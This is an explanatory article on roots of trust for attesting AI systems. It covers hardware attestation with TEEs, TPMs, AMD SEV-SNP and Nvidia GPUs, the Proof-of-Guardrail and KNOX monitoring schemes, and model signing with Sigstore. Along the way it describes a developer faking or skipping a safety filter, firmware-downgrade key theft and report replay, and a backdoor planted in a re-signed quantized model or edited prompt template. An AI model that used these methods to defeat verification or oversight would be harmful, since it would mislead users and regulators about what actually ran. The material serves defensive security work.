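# Roots of trust for attesting AI systems: hardware keys, software signing and vendor keys

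## What a signature on an AI policy proves, and why it needs a root of trust

An attestation is a signed statement about what a computer system is or what code it runs, written for someone who cannot inspect the system directly. For AI, the statement might be that a particular model produced a reply, or that a particular safety filter checked the reply before the user saw it. The signature can be checked in a few milliseconds, but its worth depends on who controls the signing key and why anyone should believe that party. The checking must eventually stop at a key or component that the user trusts without further proof, which engineers call the root of trust.

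SaharaLabsAI's demonstration page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents*, describes a finance chatbot named ALICE Finance Copilot that advertises fact-checked responses. A user asks it whether to invest in ALICE stock. The fact-checking filter, if there is one, runs on a server that the user will never see. If the developer forgot to switch the filter on, or switched it off to save money, the replies would look just like filtered ones, so the user has only the developer's word that they were checked.

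### What a signature establishes

Suppose the developer tries to do better by signing each reply together with the sentence "this reply passed filter F". Signing usually starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, requires an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the text, and changing one character changes the hash. The developer feeds the hash and a secret private key into a signing algorithm, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

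A valid signature shows which key signed a text, but not who owns the key. NIST gives the example of someone who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States; the signature will pass. A certificate identifies the key's owner. It is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner, signed by a certification authority that the recipient trusts. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up, forming a certificate chain. To check the chain, the recipient verifies every signature in it until they reach a key they already hold.

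A signature also doesn't prove that the signed statement is true. A developer can sign "this reply passed filter F" whether or not filter F ran, and the signature will be valid either way. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) makes this point about signed logs of what AI agents do. If someone swaps the model or disables a filter, the log can still be well formed and correctly signed, because the software under suspicion writes every field in it, a problem Sokolov describes as "the witness is also the suspect". The signature protects the statement against later alteration by outsiders. If the developer lied in the first place, the signature only provides a record of the lie that the developer will find hard to disown.

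What the user needs is a signer other than the developer's own software, placed where it can observe which software the machine loaded. Two kinds of component do this:

- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor, isolated by hardware, whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation requires it. A TEE can also hash the code that someone loads into it and sign the hash. The hash is a measurement, and the signed document that carries it is an attestation report.
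- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component that records measurements while a computer starts up and signs them on request. The final values in its registers depend on the exact sequence of software that the computer loaded, so a different boot program or kernel leaves different values.

NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys. The device stores a signing key and signs data with it on request without revealing the key. This makes the key hard to steal, but an HSM can't observe what an AI system did, so it will sign false statements about the system too.

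### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) uses a TEE to let a developer prove to chatbot users that a reply came out of a specific open-source filter, without showing anyone the rest of the agent. The secrecy matters because developers treat system prompts and other parts of an agent as proprietary, and there is no auditor whom users on every platform would accept.

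The developer has a private agent *A* and a public filter *g*. A public wrapper program *f* bundles the filter with its settings, and all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through *f*. The developer loads *f* into the TEE, which hashes it during loading to produce the measurement *m*. The wrapper takes in the agent only after this, as a secret input, so the agent can stay private and changing it does not change *m*.

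When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the filter and obtains a reply *r*. It then computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the TEE for an attestation report. The TEE puts *m* and *d* into the report and signs it with an attestation key that the developer does not hold. The user receives the reply and the report, and can check them offline:

1. The user checks the signature on the report and the certificate chain of the key that made it. If anyone has altered the report, even by one byte, the signature fails.
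2. The user compares *m* with the expected measurement of the public program *f*, which anyone can compute from the source code. If the developer has changed the filter, or left it out, the two values differ.
3. The user hashes the message that went out and the reply that came back, and compares the result with *d*. If the developer has substituted another reply, the hashes differ.

The signature shows that the TEE produced the report, and *m* shows which program the TEE had loaded, but none of these checks directly shows that the filter ran. Someone has to read the source code of *f* to confirm that it releases no reply until the filter has processed it, and that it computes *d* from the real message and the real reply. Jin and colleagues warn that the unmeasured agent might, for instance, exploit a flaw in *f* to run its own commands inside the TEE, and they suggest restricting what the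 developer loads afterwards to prompts and other material that cannot execute.

They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans, uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram, and ran it on Nitro Enclaves, the TEE of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The measured program consists of a small Linux kernel, supporting software and a start-up script. The script isolates the network and starts a local server that applies the filter, and OpenClaw must send every request to a language model through this server. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the build command prints one hash for the complete image, one for the kernel and start-up files, and one for the applications. A user compares these expected values with the ones in the report. If the developer starts the enclave in debug mode, the report contains only zeros in place of these hashes, which a user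 who checked the signature but skipped the comparison would not notice.

Jin and colleagues then simulated a dishonest developer. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the reply in another 100, and the checks caught every change. These results show that the parts work together correctly, but not how strong the TEE is. Any working hash or signature would catch such changes, and none of the trials tried to steal the attestation key or make the enclave report a false measurement. The experiment assumes that Amazon prevents both.

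The trials also leave out replay, in which an attacker presents an old but genuine report as a new one. The usual defence is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the user sends and that the signed report must contain. Sokolov tested this on a software emulator of a TPM, using a signed record of an agent's action instead of a chatbot reply. Verification caught an old report checked against a new nonce, a swapped model measurement, and a forged action record presented with a genuine report. The test shows that the protocol works but provides no evidence about real hardware. Amazon's report format has an optional field for a nonce, so a system like Proof-of-Guardrail could use the same defence.

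The proof mainly adds delay and memory use for users and developers. Jin and colleagues report 34% extra latency on average. Their four measurements range from 25% to 38%, with a plain mean nearer 30%, so the 34% must be weighted in some other way. Times also varied a lot between requests. In the enclave, generating a reply to a message from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to chatbots, took 2.8 ± 1.7 seconds. Producing the attestation added about 100 milliseconds and checking it took 5, both far less than the fact-checking filter, which took about 20 seconds per reply in the enclave and 16 outside it.

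The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 compared with $0.0104. The ratio is high because OpenClaw needs only a very small server, while the enclave needs a larger one that can hold its entire contents in memory. A month of continuous use costs about $140 on the larger server and $8 on the smaller one. The extra cost may be too much for a hobbyist's bot, but it is minor for a company selling financial advice.

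The filter is the weaker part of the arrangement. On the ToxicChat messages, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Loki, the fact-checking tool, recognised 81% of the false replies in its test but rejected 39% of the true ones. Because the filter is public, a developer with bad intentions can also practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

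The proof is further limited because neither Llama Guard 3 nor GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, ran inside the enclave. The enclave sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models over the internet. The measurement therefore covers the code that calls the models and acts on their answers, but a user who accepts the attestation also has to trust OpenRouter to have run the model that the code requested. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services, since the source code shows which ones the enclave calls.

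In the Telegram demonstration, the bot can offer an attestation unprompted when someone asks a risky question. In that version, *d* covers only the reply, not the user's message. This matters little when a user asks about putting $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, because the bot's refusal repeats the sum and the circumstances. But the attestation for a reply such as "yes, that is safe" would be equally valid whatever the user had asked.

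### Who certified the key

All of this depends on the attestation key, so it matters where that key's certificate came from. In this experiment it came from Amazon. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, each report includes the certificate for the key that signed it and a bundle of further certificates. The user checks these one by one up to a root certificate, which names Amazon as its organisation and is valid for 30 years. Amazon offers the root certificate for download and publishes its fingerprint on the documentation page so that users can check they have the right file.

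If the fingerprint matches, users know they hold the certificate Amazon published. They still have to take Amazon's word that it keeps the private key safe and that the Nitro Hypervisor measures enclaves correctly. The hypervisor is the layer that produces the reports, and AWS names it as the root of trust.

The user still has to take a company's word, but Amazon has less reason to lie than the developer of a finance bot. The developer gains directly from pretending to run a filter, whereas Amazon gains next to nothing from helping one customer pretend and would lose a great deal if it came out. This benefit comes entirely from the two being different parties with different interests. If Amazon used the same key to attest that its own chatbot had run a filter, the user would again be relying on the word of the company that gains from the pretence.

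The user could then ask who vouches for Amazon. An auditor might inspect Amazon's key handling and sign a report, but then the auditor's key needs a certificate. A chip underneath the hypervisor might measure it, but then somebody has to certify the chip's key. Factories face the same regress. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a manufacturer that generates attestation keys and copies them onto devices. The manufacturer encrypts the keys to keep them confidential on the way, but the encryption needs its own key, which someone must have delivered securely beforehand. The paper calls these "recursive problems". Cryptography alone does not end the recursion, so manufacturers add physical protection, such as a sealed-off area of silicon or a locked building that only a few people may enter.

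Definitions of the term reflect this. Another NIST glossary entry, *roots of trust*, gives two definitions, one of which is a starting point that is implicitly trusted. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that are backed only by somebody's assurance, with no evidence. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality that a system has or lacks, from trust, a choice that someone makes about the system. Evidence about Amazon's record or a chip's design can make the choice of a root more or less sensible, but it cannot prove that the root is trustworthy.

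Their document, better known by its number, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. It supplies the usual vocabulary for the parties to an attestation, and the vocabulary helps because it separates jobs that a product may run together. Applied to Proof-of-Guardrail, it looks like this:

| Term in RFC 9334 | Meaning | In Proof-of-Guardrail |
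|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The enclave, together with the Nitro system that measures it |
| Evidence | The claims that someone must check | The attestation report with *m* and *d* |
| Endorsement | An assurance, often from a manufacturer, that the attester can measure and sign reliably | Amazon's certificates for the attestation key |
| Reference values | The known-good values to compare with the evidence | The expected *m*, computed from the public source code |
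| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements, reference values and a policy | The user's checking program |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The user, deciding whether to take the advice |

Here the user is both verifier and relying party, which RFC 9334 allows. In other settings, a bank or regulator might leave the checking to a specialised service and see only its verdict, in which case it must also trust the service's key. Endorsements and reference values serve different purposes. Amazon's endorsement covers the machinery that measures and signs, not the quality of the measured program. Whoever supplies the reference value or has read the code has to judge the program, so a reference value can be worthless even when the root of trust is excellent.

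The attester can also include more components than it appears to. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. If that component supplies false measurements, the TPM will sign them with a genuine key. A user who trusts the TPM's signature is therefore also trusting the component that supplies the measurements.

### Three parties behind the phrase "vendor key"

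Discussions of attestation often turn on a "vendor key", and the phrase can refer to keys in the hands of three quite different parties.

The root of trust may be the chip maker's key, as it is in *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026). KNOX is a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which regulators can monitor an AI system before it goes on the market. For every prompt, it draws up a policy that lists the applicable regulations, the tool calls the agent should need and the system calls it may make. A monitor checks each of the agent's actions against this policy, blocks any that don't match and records the verdict. All of this runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips, and the hardware's attestation includes both the policy and the verdicts. Several regulators can check the same evidence without trusting one another or the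 company under review.

Anyone relying on KNOX must trust Intel and Nvidia. Duddu and colleagues treat the server as untrusted, including its operating system and hypervisor, whereas in Proof-of-Guardrail the hypervisor is the root of trust. KNOX still requires some trust in the machine's owner, because its threat model excludes attacks by anyone with physical access to the hardware.

The phrase may also mean the cloud operator's key, as with Amazon's certificates for Nitro Enclaves. The company that vouches for the measurement then also owns and runs the machine. Jin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the developer has to rely on the cloud service anyway and no other organisation needs to be involved.

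It may also mean the AI developer's own key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) reviews several formats for receipts, which are signed records of single actions by an AI agent. In one of them, an open specification called Agent Receipts that Otto Jongerius maintains, the platform that runs the agent signs the receipts, so the party whose conduct is in question holds the key. In other designs, a gateway within the same operator's domain signs them instead. Such a receipt is no better evidence that something happened than the signed sentence "this reply passed filter F". It can still be useful afterwards. NIST notes that the recipient of a signed message can show it to a third party as evidence of who signed it, so if a developer's receipts turn out to be false, a recipient can use them as evidence that the developer signed false statements.

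These parties are not always separate companies. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, observes that customers benefit when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate, because the two are then less likely to collude, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. In a data centre that uses its operator's own chips, the chip maker's key and the cloud operator's key belong to one company. If that company also offers an AI model, the same signature can come from a "vendor key" in all three senses of the term.

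Designers of these systems disagree about which root to choose. Some favour keys in hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) argues that software and firmware make a weaker foundation because they are more exposed to attack and easier to modify. Supporters of software signing want publishers to sign their code with replaceable keys and record each release in a public log, where outsiders can notice an unauthorised build. Those who favour a cloud or platform vendor's key argue that customers already depend on the vendor to run their machines, so relying on its signature adds no new party to trust. Others propose combining several roots, dividing a single key among many holders, or using a mathematical proof that the computation took place instead of trusting a signer.

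## The case for keys built into hardware

The finance chatbot's log comes from its developer's own software, so a stronger signature on the log doesn't help. Advocates of hardware keys therefore want evidence from a component that sits beneath that software and that the developer cannot rewrite.

Sokolov compares this with the two records kept on an aircraft. The crew may keep a careful and honest logbook, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the crew. The manufacturer seals the flight recorder before delivery, and an independent investigator later opens it under supervision. The crew controls neither step, so nobody has to take its word for the recording. A chip with a built-in key should work the same way, since the chip maker installs the key and an outside verifier checks what the key has signed. Sokolov would also keep the logbook, because a chip's measurements don't show who approved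 an action or why.

### Tying an agent's log to the state of the machine

Sokolov's experiment with an emulated TPM joined the two records. Sokolov hashed the outcome of an agent's action together with a nonce and had the TPM include the result in its signed report. The TPM's registers held measurements from a simulated start-up, one of which represented the model. A checking program then compared the registers with recorded good values and tested the signature and the nonce. There were four cases:

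| What Sokolov presented | What the checks found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The expected machine state and a fresh nonce | Valid signature, registers match | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | Valid signature, registers differ | Contested |
| An earlier report in answer to a new nonce | The nonce is wrong | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine report | The outcome does not fit the report | Rejected |

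A log alone would miss the contested case, because it would still name the model that the operator claimed to run.

The emulator, swtpm, ran on an ordinary workstation. The model's measurement was a placeholder instead of the hash of a real model, and the agent's record was synthetic. Whoever runs an emulator can read its key and use it to sign any report, which a real chip is supposed to prevent.

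The report shows that an outcome was paired with a particular machine state, but it doesn't guarantee that a third party can reproduce that outcome. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so rerunning the same model on the same input may give a different answer. To make the answer reproducible, the operator would also have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The third party would need a matching numerical setup, because graphics chips can round the same sum differently depending on the order of the additions.

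### From a fused secret to a signed report

AMD's server processors are a real example of this. A feature called SEV-SNP lets them run confidential virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the feature, starting with the hardware. All three work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. SEV-SNP's design assumes that the cloud operator's hypervisor is an attacker that can read and write the host's memory, pause the virtual machine, and decide which physical memory it gets.

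AMD writes secrets into the chip's fuses at the factory, and the fuses hold those values permanently. The same piece of silicon contains the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor that has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. No software on the main cores, however privileged, can read the Secure Processor's internal state.

The chip signs reports with an attestation key that it derives from the fused secret and the version numbers of its firmware. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines this key, the VCEK, as a private key unique to each chip running a specific combination of firmware versions. Two chips with identical firmware therefore have different keys, and a chip's key changes when its owner installs a security update.

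A verifier has no reason to trust a key that a chip has computed for itself, so AMD certifies the key. The verifier sends AMD the chip's identifier and firmware versions, and AMD generates a certificate for the matching key. An intermediate key signs this certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years, and the chip's certificate for seven. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to store a known copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could send a fake to someone who downloads it each time.

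The certificate identifies the chip, and the measurement identifies the software. As the virtual machine starts up, the Secure Processor loads its initial memory one page at a time and updates a running hash:

*D*ₙ = SHA-384(*D*ₙ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page *n*), address, page type, permissions)

Here SHA-384 is a hash function and *D*ₙ₋₁ is the result for the previous page. The final result is the measurement. Each result feeds into the next, so the measurement changes if anyone alters a byte, moves a page to another address or loads the pages in a different order. In a typical launch, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel and start-up files, the options passed to the kernel, and the processor's initial state.

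The measurement leaves out whatever the machine loads later, such as files from a disk or code from the network. An AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, would normally arrive this way. To cover them, the operator has to design the measured software to hash the weights before using them and add the hash to the evidence. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this today.

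Once running, the virtual machine can request an attestation report from the Secure Processor. The request travels through an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read or modify. The report contains the measurement, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions and settings, including whether the owner has allowed debugging. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in. If the verifier sends a nonce, the virtual machine copies it into this field before the Secure Processor signs the report.

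The same field allows one report to cover a long conversation. The virtual machine generates a key pair for its encrypted connection with the user and puts a hash of the public key into the report. The user's software checks that the connection uses this key, which shows that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine. The chip doesn't have to sign a new report for every reply, whereas the TEE in Proof-of-Guardrail does sign one for each reply. But the measurement describes the virtual machine at launch. If someone breaks into it an hour later, the report stays the same and the connection still looks genuine.

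### A key that changes with the firmware

Firmware has bugs, and a bug in the component that signs reports is especially awkward. The Trusted Computing Group describes the difficulty of recovering from a flaw that "could cause the device to lie about its current state". If a verifier wants proof that a machine has installed the latest fix, the machine's report comes from firmware that may still have the flaw.

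AMD's earlier chips were vulnerable to this attack. Each chip signed its reports with one fixed key, and the firmware version was just a number in the report. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* how an attacker could install an old version of the firmware, exploit a flaw in it to steal the key, and then sign reports stating any version. AMD could fix the flaw in the next release, but the stolen key remained valid because the chip had no other.

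With SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware version. According to AMD's January 2020 white paper, *AMD SEV-SNP*, the chip builds the key using hash functions, so that a machine with old firmware "cannot fake being a newer TCB". The TCB, or trusted computing base, here means the firmware that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

Shen and Qin worked out the derivation on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip has a root seed, *R*, which only the permanent start-up code is supposed to read. This code hashes *R* a number of times that depends on the firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. If there were only four versions, numbered 0 to 3, the values would be as follows, where H is the hash function:

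| Firmware version | Times the code hashes *R* | Chain value | Seed for this version's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (newest) | 0 | *c*₃ = *R* | H(zeros, *c*₃) |
| 2 | 1 | *c*₂ = H(*R*) | H(zeros, *c*₂) |
| 1 | 2 | *c*₁ = H(H(*R*)) | H(zeros, *c*₁) |
| 0 (oldest) | 3 | *c*₀ = H(H(H(*R*))) | H(zeros, *c*₀) |

The last column has one extra hash, of a fixed string of zeros followed by the chain value. This hash separates the seeds from the chain, so even version 3 never receives *R*.

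Suppose the chip starts with version 2. The start-up code computes the seed for version 2, passes it and *c*₁ to the firmware, and then locks away *R*. From *c*₁ the firmware can compute the seed for version 1, and by hashing once more it can compute *c*₀ and the seed for version 0. To compute the seed for version 3, it would need *R*, which it could get only by running the hash function backwards. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good hash function.

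Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in version 1 and steals everything that version 1 holds. AMD releases version 2 with a fix, and verifiers start to reject reports from older versions. The attacker can forge reports for versions 0 and 1, but not for version 2. AMD writes the version numbers into each key's certificate, so the attacker can't get a forged report accepted by putting a higher version number in it.

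One reason to let new firmware compute old keys is that AMD's certificate for the new key may not be available just after an update. Asad and colleagues explain that the machine can keep signing with the previous version's key in the meantime. The attestation report lists the running firmware version and the signing key's version separately.

On Milan chips the version numbers run from 0 to 255, and the procedure repeats for three layers of updatable code: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. Each layer's seed is the starting point for the next, so the final key depends on all three versions. The scheme works only while *R* stays secret, since anyone who has *R* can compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin extracted *R* from Milan chips using only software.

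### Attesting the graphics chip together with the processor

Most of a large language model's computation happens on graphics chips (GPUs), which an attestation of the main processor does not cover. Nvidia's recent GPUs can produce their own attestation reports. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key, fused in at the factory, that software, firmware and the host computer cannot read. Another Nvidia post describes how the GPU measures its own firmware as it starts, then opens an encrypted session with its driver inside the processor's TEE and signs a set of measurements for the user to check.

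Valid reports from a processor and a GPU do not prove that the two chips are working together, because an operator could show a genuine report from one GPU while running the model on another. The usual remedy is to have measured software inside the processor's TEE collect the GPU's report and tie it to the processor's own. Nvidia's attestation service accepts such a bundle, with measurements from an AMD or Intel processor, and compares it with known-good values. A user of this service has to trust Nvidia for both the GPU's key and the result of the check.

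*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets model providers prove facts about how they trained or ran a model. The system runs on an Nvidia H100 GPU and a processor with Intel TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP. A program inside the confidential virtual machine carries out an operation such as fine-tuning a model or answering a query. The program also hashes the inputs and outputs, obtains the GPU's attestation, and puts all of this in the field that Intel's report reserves for user data.

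Intel's processor then produces the report and adds a code that only the same processor can check. A separate Intel program, running in its own TEE, checks the code and signs a version of the report that outsiders can verify. A regulator gets one signature that covers the operation, the data and both chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, compared with the same confidential hardware without the extra measurements.

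A training dataset like the Pile, which has more than 800 gigabytes of text, does not fit in the protected memory, and training programs read its records from disk in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order, so the system uses one that gives the same result in any order. It updates the hash as each record arrives, so tampering with the data on disk still changes the result.

The group also used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to check that a dishonest provider could not forge the evidence. The analysis assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks, including swapping the GPUs.

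### Withholding the model from machines that fail

The Trusted Computing Group argues that the verifier must hold something it can grant or refuse based on the attestation, and that attestations have no effect on security if they go into a log no one reads. For AI systems, the obvious thing to refuse is the key that decrypts the model.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model and wants to license it to a customer. If the customer receives the weights in readable form, it can copy them and stop paying. The company therefore encrypts the weights before shipping them. It gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that itself runs in a TEE, along with a policy specifying which code may receive the key. The customer's machine sends the broker an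 attestation. If the attestation matches the policy, the broker releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If the customer has changed the program or its start-up options, the broker withholds the key and the machine can't decrypt the weights.

This gives hardware attestation an advantage for enforcing policy. The company could include a safety filter in the code that the broker requires. A customer who removed the filter would lose access to the model, even if no user ever checked a report.

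Confidential AI runs many programs on each confidential virtual machine, but the launch measurement covers only the machine, not the programs that start on it later. With launch measurements alone, two different programs on the same machine would have identical attestations, and one could fetch the other's secrets. The engineers therefore had to give each program its own identity and bind that to the attestation report as well.

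In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of arrangement. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The machine first requests a single-use challenge (the nonce) from the broker. Its attestation ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a key for receiving the secret. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, and checks that no certificate has been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can open it.

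The public demonstration doesn't test any of this on real chips. It runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google, but a company that wants to protect its weights would have to repeat that test on the machines it plans to use.

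Tying access to attestation also makes false alarms expensive. The Trusted Computing Group points out that an AI supercomputer may need almost all of its components to work, so a bug in the attestation of one part can leave hardware worth millions idle.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a model down because the chips encrypt what passes between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, on the same machine with the same disks. The cost depends heavily on the workload and on the software:

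| Workload | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering queries, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Answering queries, four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| Answering queries, eight GPUs, long replies | About 3% |
| Answering queries, eight GPUs, short replies | About 14% |
| Answering queries, one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 11–13% more time per step |
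| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Long replies here are 2,048 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and short replies are 256. The figure for one GPU with patched software is slightly too favorable. Asad and Grunseid measured a median overhead of 1.2% and a maximum of 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and reply length.

The calculation is hardly slower. Part of the slowdown comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In one test, producing the next token for a batch of eight requests took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise lasted 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and sending them as a bundle. The extreme figure of 34–39% arose because the unpatched program normally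 copies results back while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for each copy to finish.

With several GPUs, the data they exchange must also be encrypted, which reduces the bandwidth between them by 10–18%. Software can't remove this loss. The loss mostly slows prompt processing, so it matters less when the reply is long. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

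Nvidia's tests on the newer B300 chip gave similar results. Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the fourteen configurations in its table lost 2% or less. The losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, with a mean just under 4%. Both sets of figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, though the companies publish enough detail for a customer to repeat the tests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

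Slowdowns this small are a weak objection to hardware attestation for most chatbots. Speed is a more serious objection for training, and for anyone whose software lacks the patches.

### What the user has to accept

Customers of an ordinary cloud service have to trust its hypervisor, its management software and all the staff who can reach them. Customers can't verify the operator's safeguards, such as background checks and access audits, from outside. Asad and colleagues say that with SEV-SNP, the customer exchanges trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". This is probably the best argument for hardware keys, because a short, public list of assumptions is easier to examine than a large company's internal procedures.

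Sokolov concedes that hardware "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Customers must still believe that AMD put no backdoor into the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe and issues honest certificates, and that attackers cannot exploit flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware. That is a lot to take on trust, since even a well-meaning chip maker can ship a bug.

Customers must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically. In today's clouds, that is usually the company that runs the hypervisor. The design therefore assumes that the cloud operator might do anything in software but will not tamper with the circuit board. The comparison with a flight recorder is weakest here, because the operator of an AI system, or its cloud provider, may have the sealed device in its building for years.

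Above all, the key must stay secret. Asad and colleagues argue that a failure of AMD's hardware would be "a single well-defined event", unlike the diffuse risks of an ordinary cloud, but such an event can still go unnoticed. Pogorelec observes of the Weight Custody Manifest that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. The key broker would therefore send the model's decryption key to the attacker as well as to the chip.

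## The case for software signing with public logs and outside witnesses

A stolen chip key does the most harm when nobody knows about the theft. Advocates of software signing expect some keys to leak and some signers to lie, so they want keys that a publisher can replace quickly and a public record where outsiders can spot signatures that should not exist.

Signing software runs on any computer, including machines without a TEE. It can also record facts that no chip measures, such as which manager approved a payment and which rule allowed it. But how far these records can be trusted depends heavily on who signs them.

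### Signing a model release

A model release is a folder containing the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and often a template that wraps each prompt. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing such folders. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole release. Anyone who downloads the folder can hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

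The publisher can use an ordinary key pair, a key with a company certificate, or Sigstore, an open-source project that spares publishers from keeping a key at all. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) outlines this "keyless" method:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority, issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new public key to that login.
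3. The publisher signs the release and can then delete the private key.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature.

A user checks that the certificate names the expected publisher and that the log contains the signature. The publisher has no long-lived key to steal, although a thief could still take over its GitHub account. The user also has to trust GitHub and Fulcio. Fulcio's root key has the same role as Amazon's or AMD's root key in hardware attestation, but replacing it requires no new chips because, as Sigstore notes, users' software can download new verification keys.

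Sigstore reports that PyPI, the main index of Python packages, adopted its signatures in November 2024, and that Maven Central, which distributes Java software, did so in January 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the signing format.

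Fewer people check these signatures than make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking a signature is still a manual step when data centres load models into the programs that answer queries. An add-on can check the model before the program starts, but the operator has to install it and mark which programs it applies to.

Some publishers also sign too few of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that people often edit after signing. If the publisher signed only the weights, the signature stays valid even after someone tampers with the template, which might contain a safety instruction. Signing the whole folder and checking all of it when the model runs prevents the attack.

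Even a complete signature helps only the person who loads the files. The finance chatbot's user never sees those files and must still rely on the developer's claim that the server loaded the signed version.

### Signed weights and the copies people run

People who run models on their own computers often use quantized copies, whose weights are rounded to about 4 bits each to save memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such change to a model requires a new hash and a new signature.

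The person who makes the copy usually doesn't work for the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the developer's signature does not cover the new file, and that the converter's signature shows only who made that file. A converter could plant a backdoor and sign the result, and the signature would still verify.

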